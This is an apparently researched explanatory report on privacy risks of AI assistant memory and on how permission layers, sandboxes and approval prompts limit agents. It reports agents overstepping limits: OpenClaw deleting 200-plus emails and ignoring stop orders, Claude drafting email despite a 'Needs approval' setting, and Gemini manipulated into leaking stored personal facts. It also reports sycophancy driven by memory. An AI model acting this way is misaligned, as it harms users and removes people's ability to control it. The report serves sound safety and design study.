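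The assistant usually decides what to save to memory. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 35% of the users had health information in memory.

For each new request, some systems put every stored fact into the model's context, and others retrieve facts that resemble the request in meaning. Resemblance is a poor guide to whether a fact belongs. For example, a request to plan a team dinner resembles a memory about a relative's eating disorder. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that systems retrieve even wholly irrelevant memories and that models then give them too much weight. *PersistBench* (2026) describes cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one area of life improperly affects an answer about another.

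This can change what an agent does as well as what it writes. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that memory skewed the details agents filled in when they called tools. It also made them more inclined to agree with the user against the evidence, raising the failure rate on that test from 19.3% without memory to between 37.5% and 44.9% with it. One simple fix, sorting the stored facts by area of life before showing them to the model, had little effect. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), it reduced cross-domain leakage by 8.8% on average across seven models.

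When a family shares one agent, its memory can also expose one person's information to another. *PiSAs* (2026) tested systems with several users and found that adding a partly shared memory made the completed work more thorough (65.5% complete, against 58.9% with no memory). But it also raised the rate at which information became visible where it should not have been from 11.0% to 36.5%. The rate was 10.1% when each user's memory stayed private, so the parents' plan for a surprise birthday dinner in Lisbon would be safer in a private store.

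Even an accurate memory that belongs to the right person can come up at the wrong time. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports interviews with 14 users of virtual characters and AI companions, which are chatbots built for friendship or role-play. When one user asked for an iced drink on a hot day, the companion repeated an old reminder to avoid cold things. The paper separates three permissions that most products treat as one: to keep a fact, to let it shape a response, and to mention it. A parent might want the agent to remember a child's fear of flying and choose a short route because of it, but never to mention it in an email to the airline.

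### Living with an assistant that remembers

For some people, switching off an assistant's memory would be a real loss. Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most used an assistant at least twice a week, and as a group they knew technology well. Taheri conducted the interviews, which lasted 44 to 86 minutes, and told participants that she is disabled herself.

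When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six of the 12 participants first described an instruction they had given it instead of a diagnosis. One blind participant asks it to leave out stray punctuation because a screen reader will read it aloud. Another tells it that they use a wheelchair, so that it will suggest accessible places, but has never named their condition. These participants were applying the principle of least privilege themselves, by telling the assistant only what it needed for the task.

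Six participants found it easier to tell things to an assistant than to people, because it needs the facts and doesn't judge. Three told it less than they would tell a person they trusted, because they were thinking of the company that stores the conversation. Each message goes to both the assistant and the company, so a disclosure can be appropriate for one recipient and not for the other.

Seven participants welcomed memory because it saved them from explaining themselves again. But assistants also used remembered facts where they didn't belong. One participant had mentioned that caregivers prepare things in the morning, and the assistant now ends every reminder to drink water with advice to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap. Another does research for clients, and the assistant began to list the clients' organisations as the participant's own employers. In a third case, a participant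 had deliberately kept nutrition in a separate persona, but when they asked a casual question about dinner with a friend, the assistant replied that the restaurant did not suit their diet.

In contextual integrity terms, memory changes the transmission principle. Participants had shared a fact for one task, and the assistant applied it to every task. Assistants also didn't always use the facts they stored. Five participants had seen an assistant ignore a physical limit they had stated, such as by warning someone who cannot stand not to stand up too quickly. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, but they do show that the same user can suffer from both too much memory and too little.

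### What the memory controls achieve

Assistants let users view, edit and delete what the assistants have stored, but the most thorough check so far suggests that these controls do less than people assume. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited free accounts of five products in June and July 2026. They invented two people, each with about 83 personal facts that were uncommon enough that an assistant was unlikely to guess them. Software then played these people in natural conversations, mentioning the facts without asking the assistant to remember anything. Including the tests that followed, the audit took about 3,800 sessions.

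The researchers deleted the conversations but left the stored memory in place. They looked at the memory page, asked the assistant what it remembered in general, and asked it about each fact in turn. In a separate test, they deleted both the conversations and the memory, waited 48 hours and asked again.

| Assistant | Facts kept | Facts shown on the memory page | Answers revealing a fact after full deletion |
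|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 26.7% |
| Replika | 59.0% | 38.6% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | None | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | None | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |

The memory page therefore shows users only part of what an assistant has kept, and in two products it showed none of it. Asking the assistant doesn't reveal everything either. A general question drew 26 of the 83 facts from ChatGPT, while specific questions drew 59. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants regularly asks each assistant what it knows, finds the answer about 90% right and corrects the rest. Users can fix only the errors they see this way, and the audit suggests that there may be many others.

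Deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete the facts taken from it. The first column of figures shows what remained after only the conversations were deleted. Deleting everything worked far better but not perfectly. ChatGPT still revealed one invented person's visa approval and history of ulcerative colitis, which are hard to guess. Other recovered facts, such as relationship status, have only a few possible values, so some of those answers could have been guesses. After full deletion, Gemini and Claude revealed facts more often when the invented people had pasted in text containing words like "remember" (7.9% of Gemini's answers and 5.0% of Claude's).

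Pasted text of this kind also made several assistants store more. Copilot stored 65.1% of the facts, up from 39.8%, although the user had wanted only a summary or a rewrite. Stored facts can also leave the account through the agent's actions. Gemini was the only one of the five assistants that would send email by itself in the tests, and the researchers got it to write to an outsider. Over repeated attempts, it disclosed 71% of the facts at least once, including a home address and a mother's maiden name. Some of the prompts were deliberately manipulative, so the result shows that such leaks are possible but doesn't show how often they happen. The audit used only two invented people and no paid accounts, and products change their memory systems often, so it is a better guide to the kinds of failure than to how the products rank.

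Users can prevent memories from mixing by separating them in advance. A temporary chat keeps a conversation out of memory, but the user has to choose it before knowing what will come up. Separate accounts keep memories apart more reliably, though few people will go to that much trouble. The participant whose nutrition persona interfered with dinner uses different assistants for business and personal life, and would rather explain something twice than untangle two sets of facts.

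### What should never enter memory?

If deletion is unreliable, it makes sense not to store some information at all. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 146 people about times when they had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. It derived 15 categories from 179 incidents. These include health, money and identifying details, which most privacy laws also cover, as well as negative self-image, emotionally vulnerable disclosures and tensions with friends or colleagues. Small differences mattered. For example, a person may be glad for an assistant to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job. Because the survey included only people who had wanted something forgotten, it identifies kinds of regret but can't show how common each one is.

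The researchers then built FENCE, a filter between the conversation and the memory. The user chooses once which of 15 categories to protect, and all are on by default. When a message falls into a protected category, the assistant can still use it to answer, but nothing from that conversation enters memory. The conversation itself disappears after 24 hours unless the user keeps it.

Fifteen people tried FENCE and an ordinary set of memory controls on the same task. With the ordinary controls, only three found the memory settings without help. Seven asked the assistant to forget, and two deleted the conversation, which in many products is separate from deleting the memory. Participants rated FENCE easier to understand (median 4.5 versus 3.5), more usable and more trustworthy.

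Greater trust is justified only if the filter is accurate. On a set of 1,300 test messages, the small model that FENCE runs on the user's computer caught 81.7% of the matches with a protected category, and 68.2% of its alerts were correct. It would therefore let a fair number of private conversations into memory and keep out many harmless ones. Some correct alerts would also be unwelcome. One participant pointed out that a novelist would want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past. A single sensitive remark also removes the whole conversation from memory, even if it contains months of unrelated work.

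### Control without constant management

People want control over what an assistant knows, but many don't want the work of managing it. Taheri and colleagues suggested to eight of their participants that each message have a control for whether the assistant should remember it. Four turned it down. One said they would never use it because they don't notice when the assistant saves something. Another could rule out some facts in advance ("I know my business one never needs to know about my diet") but would have to judge the rest as they came up. A third participant, who was not among the eight, wanted the assistant to remember everything and asked only to control who could open the account.

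FENCE was meant to reduce this work, but it did not clearly do so. The median rating for mental effort fell from 4 to 3 on a nine-point scale, a difference too small to be reliable with 15 people. Participants no longer had to look for things to delete, but they had to choose categories and make exceptions. The test took about an hour, so it could not show whether that effort is worthwhile over months of use.

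Still, a parent can make some choices once, at the start, such as never letting the agent keep the children's passport numbers. But the parent can't decide in advance which facts will be relevant, because that depends on tasks that haven't come up yet. All five participants who discussed a visible record of stored facts, or of where an answer's information came from, liked the idea. One wanted the assistant to say which earlier remark it was using and why. For the trip, the agent could note under the hotel search that it left out places without a lift because of a knee operation two years ago. The parent could then correct it there, without opening a settings page.

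Guo and colleagues' interviews suggest a limit to how often an agent should point out what it remembers. Several users of AI companions liked it when the companion picked up where they had left off, and one described a character repeating a familiar gesture without mentioning the past. A booking agent has more reason to tell users when it relies on a memory, because an unnoticed mistake can cost them money. But if it explained every remembered preference, such as an aisle seat, users would soon skip the explanations.

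## How are limits set on the tools an agent can use?

An agent that remembers the child's nut allergy can warn the hotel only if it can send a message. Four layers of software determine whether it can: the tools the user has connected, the access each account grants, the rules for individual actions, and any sandbox around the agent. Each layer catches different mistakes, and some designs leave a way to bypass one of them.

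### Connecting tools

An agent can't call a tool that its software doesn't offer. If the parent never connects a mailbox, the model can still write an email to the hotel, but only as text on the screen for the parent to copy.

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting agents to outside services. A service such as an airline runs an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools, what each one does and what information it needs. The agent's software fetches this list, puts it in the prompt and passes the model's requests to the server. Because the format is shared, developers don't have to build a new connection for every pairing of agent and service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, an index of help articles, covers both apps that developers build with MCP and servers that users connect themselves.

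MCP makes it easy to give an agent many tools, but the user still has to decide which servers to trust. The model reads tool descriptions written by the server's owner, so a dishonest owner could use them for prompt injection.

### What an account authorises

Most connected tools act through the user's own accounts. The usual method is OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account on another service without learning the password. To connect an email account, the user signs in with the mail provider, which lists the kinds of access the agent would get, called scopes. One scope might cover reading messages and another sending them. If the user agrees, the provider issues a token, a digital key that works only for those scopes. The provider checks the token on every request, so an agent with a token for reading can't use it to send an email, whatever the model outputs. Users of Meta's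 Muse, for example, can allow it to read email but not to send it.

Scopes are often broad, and permission to read a mailbox usually covers all of it. Users can narrow this access by giving the agent its own mailbox. *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) recommends this for users who want to share particular messages but not the whole inbox. The parent would forward the airline's and hotel's confirmations to the agent's mailbox. The agent couldn't see the rest of the parent's inbox, so it also couldn't find a confirmation the parent forgot to forward.

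The account's authorisation is separate from the agent's settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that changing an app's permission does not disconnect the app or revoke access the provider has already granted. If the parent switches ChatGPT to "always ask", the token still works, but ChatGPT has to ask before using it. The parent has to disconnect the account to end that access.

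### Rules to allow, ask or refuse

A standing rule is a reusable instruction that software enforces. It can allow a kind of action, refuse it or require the user's approval each time. When the model requests a tool call, the software checks the rules before the call can run. ChatGPT's settings for connected apps are simple standing rules. The user can choose to be asked about every action, to allow reading, to allow actions that OpenAI considers low-risk or, for some apps, to allow everything.

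Rules can conflict, so the order in which the software applies them matters. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers, Claude Code first applies rules that forbid actions. It then applies the session's permission mode, a general setting for how much the agent may do without asking. Because the forbidding rules come first, they hold even in the mode that skips nearly every other check. Rules that allow particular actions come next. If none of these settles whether the agent may act, the decision normally goes to a person or to a program the developer has written.

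Existing systems define permissions mainly in units meant for developers, such as tools and the values passed to them, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The parent may want a rule against "anything we can't cancel", but when an agent operates a browser, the software may register only a click. That click can still be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation, as Chen, Liu and colleagues point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

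An agent can also make a mistake while doing something its rules allow. James Frakes, who sells vacant land, let Muse send reminders to buyers who had gone quiet, but told it to flag any offers or negotiations. One morning he found that it had messaged a dozen buyers "$1" for properties that typically cost between $20,000 and $100,000. Because he had allowed reminders to go out unreviewed, nobody saw the faulty ones first. The Wall Street Journal columnist Nicole Nguyen tells the story in Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*. Meta pointed her to a similar case, which it blamed on a fault that put wrong characters in outgoing messages. It said it had fixed the fault.

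### Confining the agent

Rules determine whether an action runs, and a sandbox limits what the action can reach while it runs. The sandbox's limits apply regardless of why the agent is acting. For example, a command that tries to open family photos outside the permitted folder fails, whether the model made a mistake or an attacker misled it.

Muse and Dots work on computers that their makers run. According to Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, Muse has a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with its own browser, while each dot (OpenAI's name for a single agent) has a computer in the cloud. A dot can also use its owner's computer, but this access is off by default, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI presenta dots, agentes de ChatGPT que trabajan entre conversaciones*.

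Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but demanding to maintain. Users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the user's own computer breaks the isolation. Almost every step of booking a trip uses an outside service. Running the agent on a separate cloud computer protects the files on the parent's laptop but not the mailbox, because the agent can still reach it with its access token.

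### One email and one payment

Suppose the agent now wants to tell the hotel about the nut allergy and pay $1,900 for the flights.

| Layer | Email to the hotel | Payment for the flights |
|---|---|---|
| Connected tools | The parent has connected a mailbox, with a tool for sending | The agent can use the airline's tools or a browser, and has a way to pay |
| Account authorisation | The mail provider's token covers sending as well as reading | The card number works for this purchase and is under its spending cap |
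| Rules | Sending is set to "ask", so the parent sees the recipient and the text | Purchases always need approval, so the parent sees the fare and the price |
| Sandbox | Restricts which of the parent's files the agent can attach | Can restrict which websites the agent opens, but not what an approved site charges |

If the agent's token is read-only, the email fails at the second layer even if the parent has approved it. If the token also allows sending, the outcome depends on the parent's rule. Under "always allow", which Matt Robb chose for his keyboard buyers, the message goes out with no further check, even if the agent has picked a hotel with a similar name in another city. The mail provider would not detect the mistake, because the message is a valid use of the token.

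Payments usually have more barriers. Muse has separate permissions for connecting a shop, reading an inbox and authorising a purchase, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). The user must approve each purchase, even after connecting the shop and saving a card. ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop* reports that Muse is designed to pay with a one-time virtual card to hide the real card's details.

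The card network can also set limits. Global News reports that Visa's planned payment feature for ChatGPT will have built-in spending limits and mandatory approvals, and will let the agent use cards only at approved merchants. A limit enforced by the payment network can hold even when the agent's software fails. But a $5,000 cap would not stop the agent from spending $1,900 on a non-refundable fare for the wrong week. The agent may also be able to bypass the cap. If the parent's ordinary card is saved on the airline's website and the agent is signed in there, clicking "Buy" could charge that card instead.

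### Why an instruction is not a limit

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on alignment and safety research (Fortune, 2026), was trying out OpenClaw to manage her email. OpenClaw is an agent that users run on their own computers. Yue told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). It had done well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but when she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

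Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of instant messages she sent from her phone, pleading with the agent and ordering it to stop. The agent carried on until she ran to the Mac mini it was working on.

Her instruction was part of the agent's context. It made the model more likely to wait, but no other software checked the model's requests against it, so when the model requested a deletion, the tool carried it out. A bigger inbox fills the context faster, and an instruction can be lost when the software shortens the context to make room. An agent can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its context. Her orders to stop were more text in the same model's context, so they were no more binding than the first instruction.

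An enforced limit would have applied whether or not the model followed its instructions. Yue had asked the agent only to suggest deletions, which it could have done with read-only access. If the agent's access token had allowed only reading, the mail provider would have refused every deletion. A rule to ask before deleting would also have worked if software outside the model had enforced it. She would also have needed a stop button that ended the program directly.

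Agents follow instructions often enough that users can mistake an instruction for a limit. Nguyen asked her dot to help cancel some subscriptions and told it that she wanted to press the final button herself. It opened the right pages, called her when it was ready and finished the job after she clicked. Good results like this one, or like those Yue got for weeks with a test inbox, show how an agent usually behaves, but not whether anything would stop it if it behaved differently.

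Instructions are still necessary because many wishes, such as "somewhere quiet, but not dull for a ten-year-old", can't be expressed as a setting. But a limit in the account or the software is much safer than an instruction for preventing an outcome the user couldn't accept, such as losing email.

### Deciding how tightly to restrict an action

A limit is more likely to be worth the trouble when the user can't undo an action, when the action affects other people or when it involves sensitive data. OpenAI's help page similarly says that an action may need extra review if it is hard to undo, affects another service or exposes sensitive information.

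Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user, applies the first property. It lets the agent edit files inside the current project without that review, because programmers normally keep earlier versions of their code and can inspect or restore them. By default, auto mode blocks actions that cause irreversible loss, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (unneeded lines of work on a program), and it tried to delete the copies on a shared server when the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

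Some actions are also reversible only for a limited time. For example, the parent can cancel many hotel bookings without charge until a deadline, so an action that was safe to leave to the agent in January may not be safe in March.

The second property matters because other people have not agreed to bear the risk of the agent's mistakes. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the running task with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. The buyer who came to Robb's building with his family had never accepted Muse's terms. Even when the user can reverse an action, the other person may already have lost time or money.

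The sensitivity of data is easy to overlook because reading the data leaves it unchanged. A setting such as "allow read actions" is based on the idea that reading is safer than making changes. That is true of the risk of losing a file, but privacy risks begin with reading, because the agent can pass on only what it has read.

Applied to the trip, the three properties suggest limits like these.

| Action | Can the parent undo it? | Does it affect others? | How sensitive is the data? | A reasonable limit |
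|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | Nothing to undo | No | Low | Allow |
| Read the mailbox for confirmations | The agent can't unread a message | Yes, the people who wrote the emails | High | Allow only for forwarded messages |
| Hold a room with free cancellation | Yes, until the deadline | Slightly | Low | Allow, with a reminder of the deadline |
| Email the hotel about the allergy | No | Yes | High | Ask |
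| Buy a non-refundable fare | No | Yes, the whole family | High (passport details) | Ask, with a spending cap |
| Change the password on the airline account | Usually | Possibly, if the family shares it | High | Refuse |

An approval screen can show these properties to the user. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* describes cards that show the proposed operation and its details, some with a warning such as "This can't be undone". It also says that an approval covers only the proposed action and does not reverse work the agent has already done.

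### Claude Code, Muse, Dots and Instinct

In late 2026, the main products offer many of the same controls but with different defaults. Anthropic's documentation describes six permission modes for Claude Code.

| Mode | What Claude Code does without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files; asks before most edits, commands and use of the network |
| Accept edits | Also edits, moves and deletes files in the working folder |
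| Plan | Explores and proposes changes; normally makes no edits until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Runs most actions, with an automatic reviewer (a separate model) checking the riskier ones |
| Don't ask | Runs what existing rules allow and refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Runs nearly everything, except what a rule refuses |

Claude Code used to start in manual mode. Interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a popular code editor, now start in auto mode unless a setting or an administrator changes this. A model therefore handles most approvals for a programmer who never opens the settings. Claude Code displays a notice the first time this happens. In auto mode, it also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

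A user who approves a plan in Claude Code also chooses a permission mode. One option switches to auto mode, while another keeps manual review of each edit. In a session started with bypass permissions enabled, the first option turns off further permission requests instead. Someone thinking only about whether the plan is good could easily miss the choice of mode. The keyboard shortcut adds to this risk because Shift+Tab normally changes the mode but approves the plan when one is waiting for an answer.

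By default, Meta's agent Muse asks for approval before some actions and takes others without asking. Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* suggests that cautious users switch to "always ask", since the default relies on Meta's AI to recognise which actions are low-risk. A separate security agent also checks Muse's actions against the permissions the user has granted. Whatever the user chooses, Muse can sign in to a service without the model seeing the password, and it ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in a connected mailbox. An intruder who took control of Muse would therefore find it harder to use the user's email to break into other accounts.

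Custom Rules in OpenAI's Dots sort actions into those the agent may take alone, those that need approval and those it may not take (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just launched Dots*). OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check, used alongside these rules, before the agent acts. Dots always leaves password changes and money transfers between accounts to the user.

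OpenAI sets a firmer limit on what a dot can do unprompted. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes the company's help pages on this "proactive research". The dot can read connected sources and save private notes, but its research tools can't send messages, change anything in connected apps, or control a browser or computer. Custom Rules can't lift this restriction. A dot could notice overnight that the Lisbon flight had changed, but would have to go through the usual rules and checks before writing to the hotel.

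| Product | What the user sees | What the user can change | What the user can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The current mode in a status bar; requests and plans as they come up | The mode, at any time; rules for particular tools | Earlier freedom, by changing the mode or adding a rule that refuses an action |
| Muse | A live view of its browser; a record of its actions, plans and permissions | How often it asks, except about purchases; how long a permission lasts | Any permission or connected service |
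| Dots | A live view of its browser; approval requests | Custom Rules; permissions for each connected app | Connected accounts, though the dot keeps what it has already saved |

OpenAI's products share permissions for connected apps. A dot can also use an account the parent once connected for ordinary ChatGPT questions, within the permissions already granted, so it makes sense to check the list of connections before creating a dot.

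Nguyen tested Instinct, a personal agent from a startup of the same name, soon after Dots launched at the end of September 2026. Instinct had its own browser, but users couldn't watch it live or take it over to type in a password or card number. She wrote that this made her nervous. Instinct may have added a live view since. Without one, users can't step in when the agent opens the wrong page and have to rely on its messages about what it is doing.

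### Permission systems in research and in products

Few people have tested whether such settings do what their labels suggest. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and then tried five commercial agents. They considered only proposals that let individual users set the limits, because one policy can't suit everyone. In their example, a developer blocks an agent from sending passport details to any website except a recognised airline's. That rule would frustrate a traveller who uses a specialist booking service and would be too loose for someone who never wants to share the details.

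They found three common aims in the 21 proposals. Twelve try to spare users the work of writing detailed rules, eleven express the rules in a precise formal language, and twelve enforce them predictably, without relying on a model's judgement. No proposal fully achieves all three, partly because rules are easiest to state in ordinary words, which six of the systems allow, but a model usually then has to interpret them. A formal language avoids that problem, but somebody has to learn it or translate rules into it. Five systems predict the rules from the user's request and its context instead of asking the user for them.

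Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. Most of the commercial products did better on this point.

Michael and Roesner tested the five products in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (which works with files on the user's computer), Codex, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser. Where the product allowed it, they gave the agent access to a test mailbox or a folder. They tried tasks under each available setting, then revoked access and tried the tasks again. In general, users had to choose between approving actions one at a time and leaving the decisions to an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control.

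Some settings did not work as a user would expect. Claude created an email draft without asking, even though its permission for drafts was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the request was labelled as needing no approval. Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the prompt. The researchers got the same result at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic. An unwanted draft does little harm, since the user can delete it. But the only ways to prevent the behaviour were to block the tool or revoke its access entirely.

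After a user allowed Claude Cowork to delete files in a folder, that session kept the permission indefinitely. An on-screen message suggested that starting a new task would remove the permission from the old session, but it did not. The researchers found no way to withdraw it except through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.

ChatGPT's two modes applied different limits to the same account. In chat mode, it asked users to approve every action that a permission covered. In agent mode, it used a remote browser that users could not set permissions for, and it opened Gmail there without asking.

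Companies have changed their products since Michael and Roesner tested them. OpenAI's help page now describes several levels of advance permission for ChatGPT's apps, where Michael and Roesner found none. Their tests also came before the release of Muse and Dots. Users can repeat part of the test by revoking an agent's access to an account and then asking it to do something harmless there. If the agent succeeds, it still has access by some other route.

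## Do people judge permission requests carefully?

The parent can make the agent ask before it emails the hotel, but this protects the family only if the parent reads the request. Researchers began studying how people answer such requests on phones and in web browsers long before AI agents existed.

### Phones and browsers

Early Android phones listed an app's permissions on the last screen before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports an online survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In both, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. In the laboratory study, 42% of participants did not know the permissions existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Still, about a fifth of the laboratory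 group knew about the permissions and understood them reasonably well.

People took browser warnings more seriously than Android's permission lists. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. One likely reason is that a browser shows these warnings only when it detects signs of a specific problem, whereas Android showed its list for every app.

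People also respond less to a signal the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found that people heeded permission warnings much less by the end of three weeks. The decline was far slower when the appearance of the warnings kept changing. An earlier study by the same team, quoted in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018), found that attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline over a working week. Habituation can also spread from ordinary notifications to security warnings that resemble them. It may be a particular problem with agents, because a request to delete a folder can look much like the 40 requests before it.

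### What Claude Code users approve

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people must approve many requests. Anthropic's earlier account of Claude Code's auto mode used the term and reported that users approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

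Many users had also set Claude Code to ask for permission less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands (typed instructions that operate a computer). Some of these rules allow any command. Many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which has almost the same effect because the program can delete files or send data. Anthropic gives figures of 5% and 43% for these two kinds of rule, but doesn't make clear whether they are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. About half of active users had given Claude Code very broad access in the first case, and about a quarter in the second.

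62% of users had at some point turned on the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

A 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%, while someone who never looks will approve 100%. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise from 93% to 97% also has several possible explanations. Users may have become less attentive, but newer models may also have proposed fewer bad commands, and the users who still answer requests may be different because those who bypass the checks are no longer counted.

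The figure for plans shows that Claude Code users don't approve everything they see. But people reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different approach. A researcher who wants to measure attention therefore needs a request that the user clearly ought to refuse.

### What developers say they do

A high approval rate could also come from people who skim routine requests and slow down for risky ones. Many software practitioners say they do this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Reading every request carefully would lose some of the speed that makes an agent useful. One interviewee said, "Every 10 seconds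 I have to click something."

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. 64% said they often did this for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, so the developers reported being somewhat selective.

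However, developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing the code can't make up for a careless approval, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

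Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. A gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey doesn't show why, but it gives little reason to expect that publicising incidents will make people review requests more carefully.

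Both surveys rely on people's own accounts, which can't include dangerous requests they approved without noticing.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic directly tested whether people pay attention to permission requests. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission requests. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the study recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no harm.

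Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. In a sample this large, chance would typically shift that figure by only about two percentage points. Such a low refusal rate makes it unlikely that people skim safe requests but reliably stop at dangerous ones.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's automatic reviewer, which blocked 937 of them. Readers can calculate the full breakdown from the published counts.

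| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little protection to the automatic reviewer. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so about one in ten of all the commands got past both. If the testers and the reviewer had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Perhaps the commands that the reviewer missed also looked less alarming to people.

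Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it can account for only a small part of the failure to stop dangerous commands. If the refusal rate had stayed at 17%, about 179 testers would have stopped the command instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it. Most of the inattention was there from the start, though some testers may have already formed the habit of clicking "allow" in earlier work.

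The decline is also uncertain. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command would appear. People who click quickly may get through more requests and so make up more of the later group.

### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files or projects at risk, so they might reasonably have approved commands they would refuse at work. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The lack of risk seems likely to have the stronger effect, so developers protecting their own work probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. The rate would still have to be almost four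 times as high for them to refuse half.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the automatic reviewer rejected harmless commands in this experiment. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% figure alone doesn't show good judgement.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic conceded in its earlier account that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured how typical testers behave, not how well a careful person could do.

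An independent experiment also found that few people notice when an agent goes wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks such as choosing a job candidate or planning a trip, using agents they had secretly compromised. When the only protection was a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed a problem, even counting those who were unsure. Participants were judging the agent's output rather than a permission request, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's. But the experiment shows that people also miss problems outside coding and outside one company's test.

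### More informative requests

Even an attentive person can't judge a request that leaves out the relevant facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

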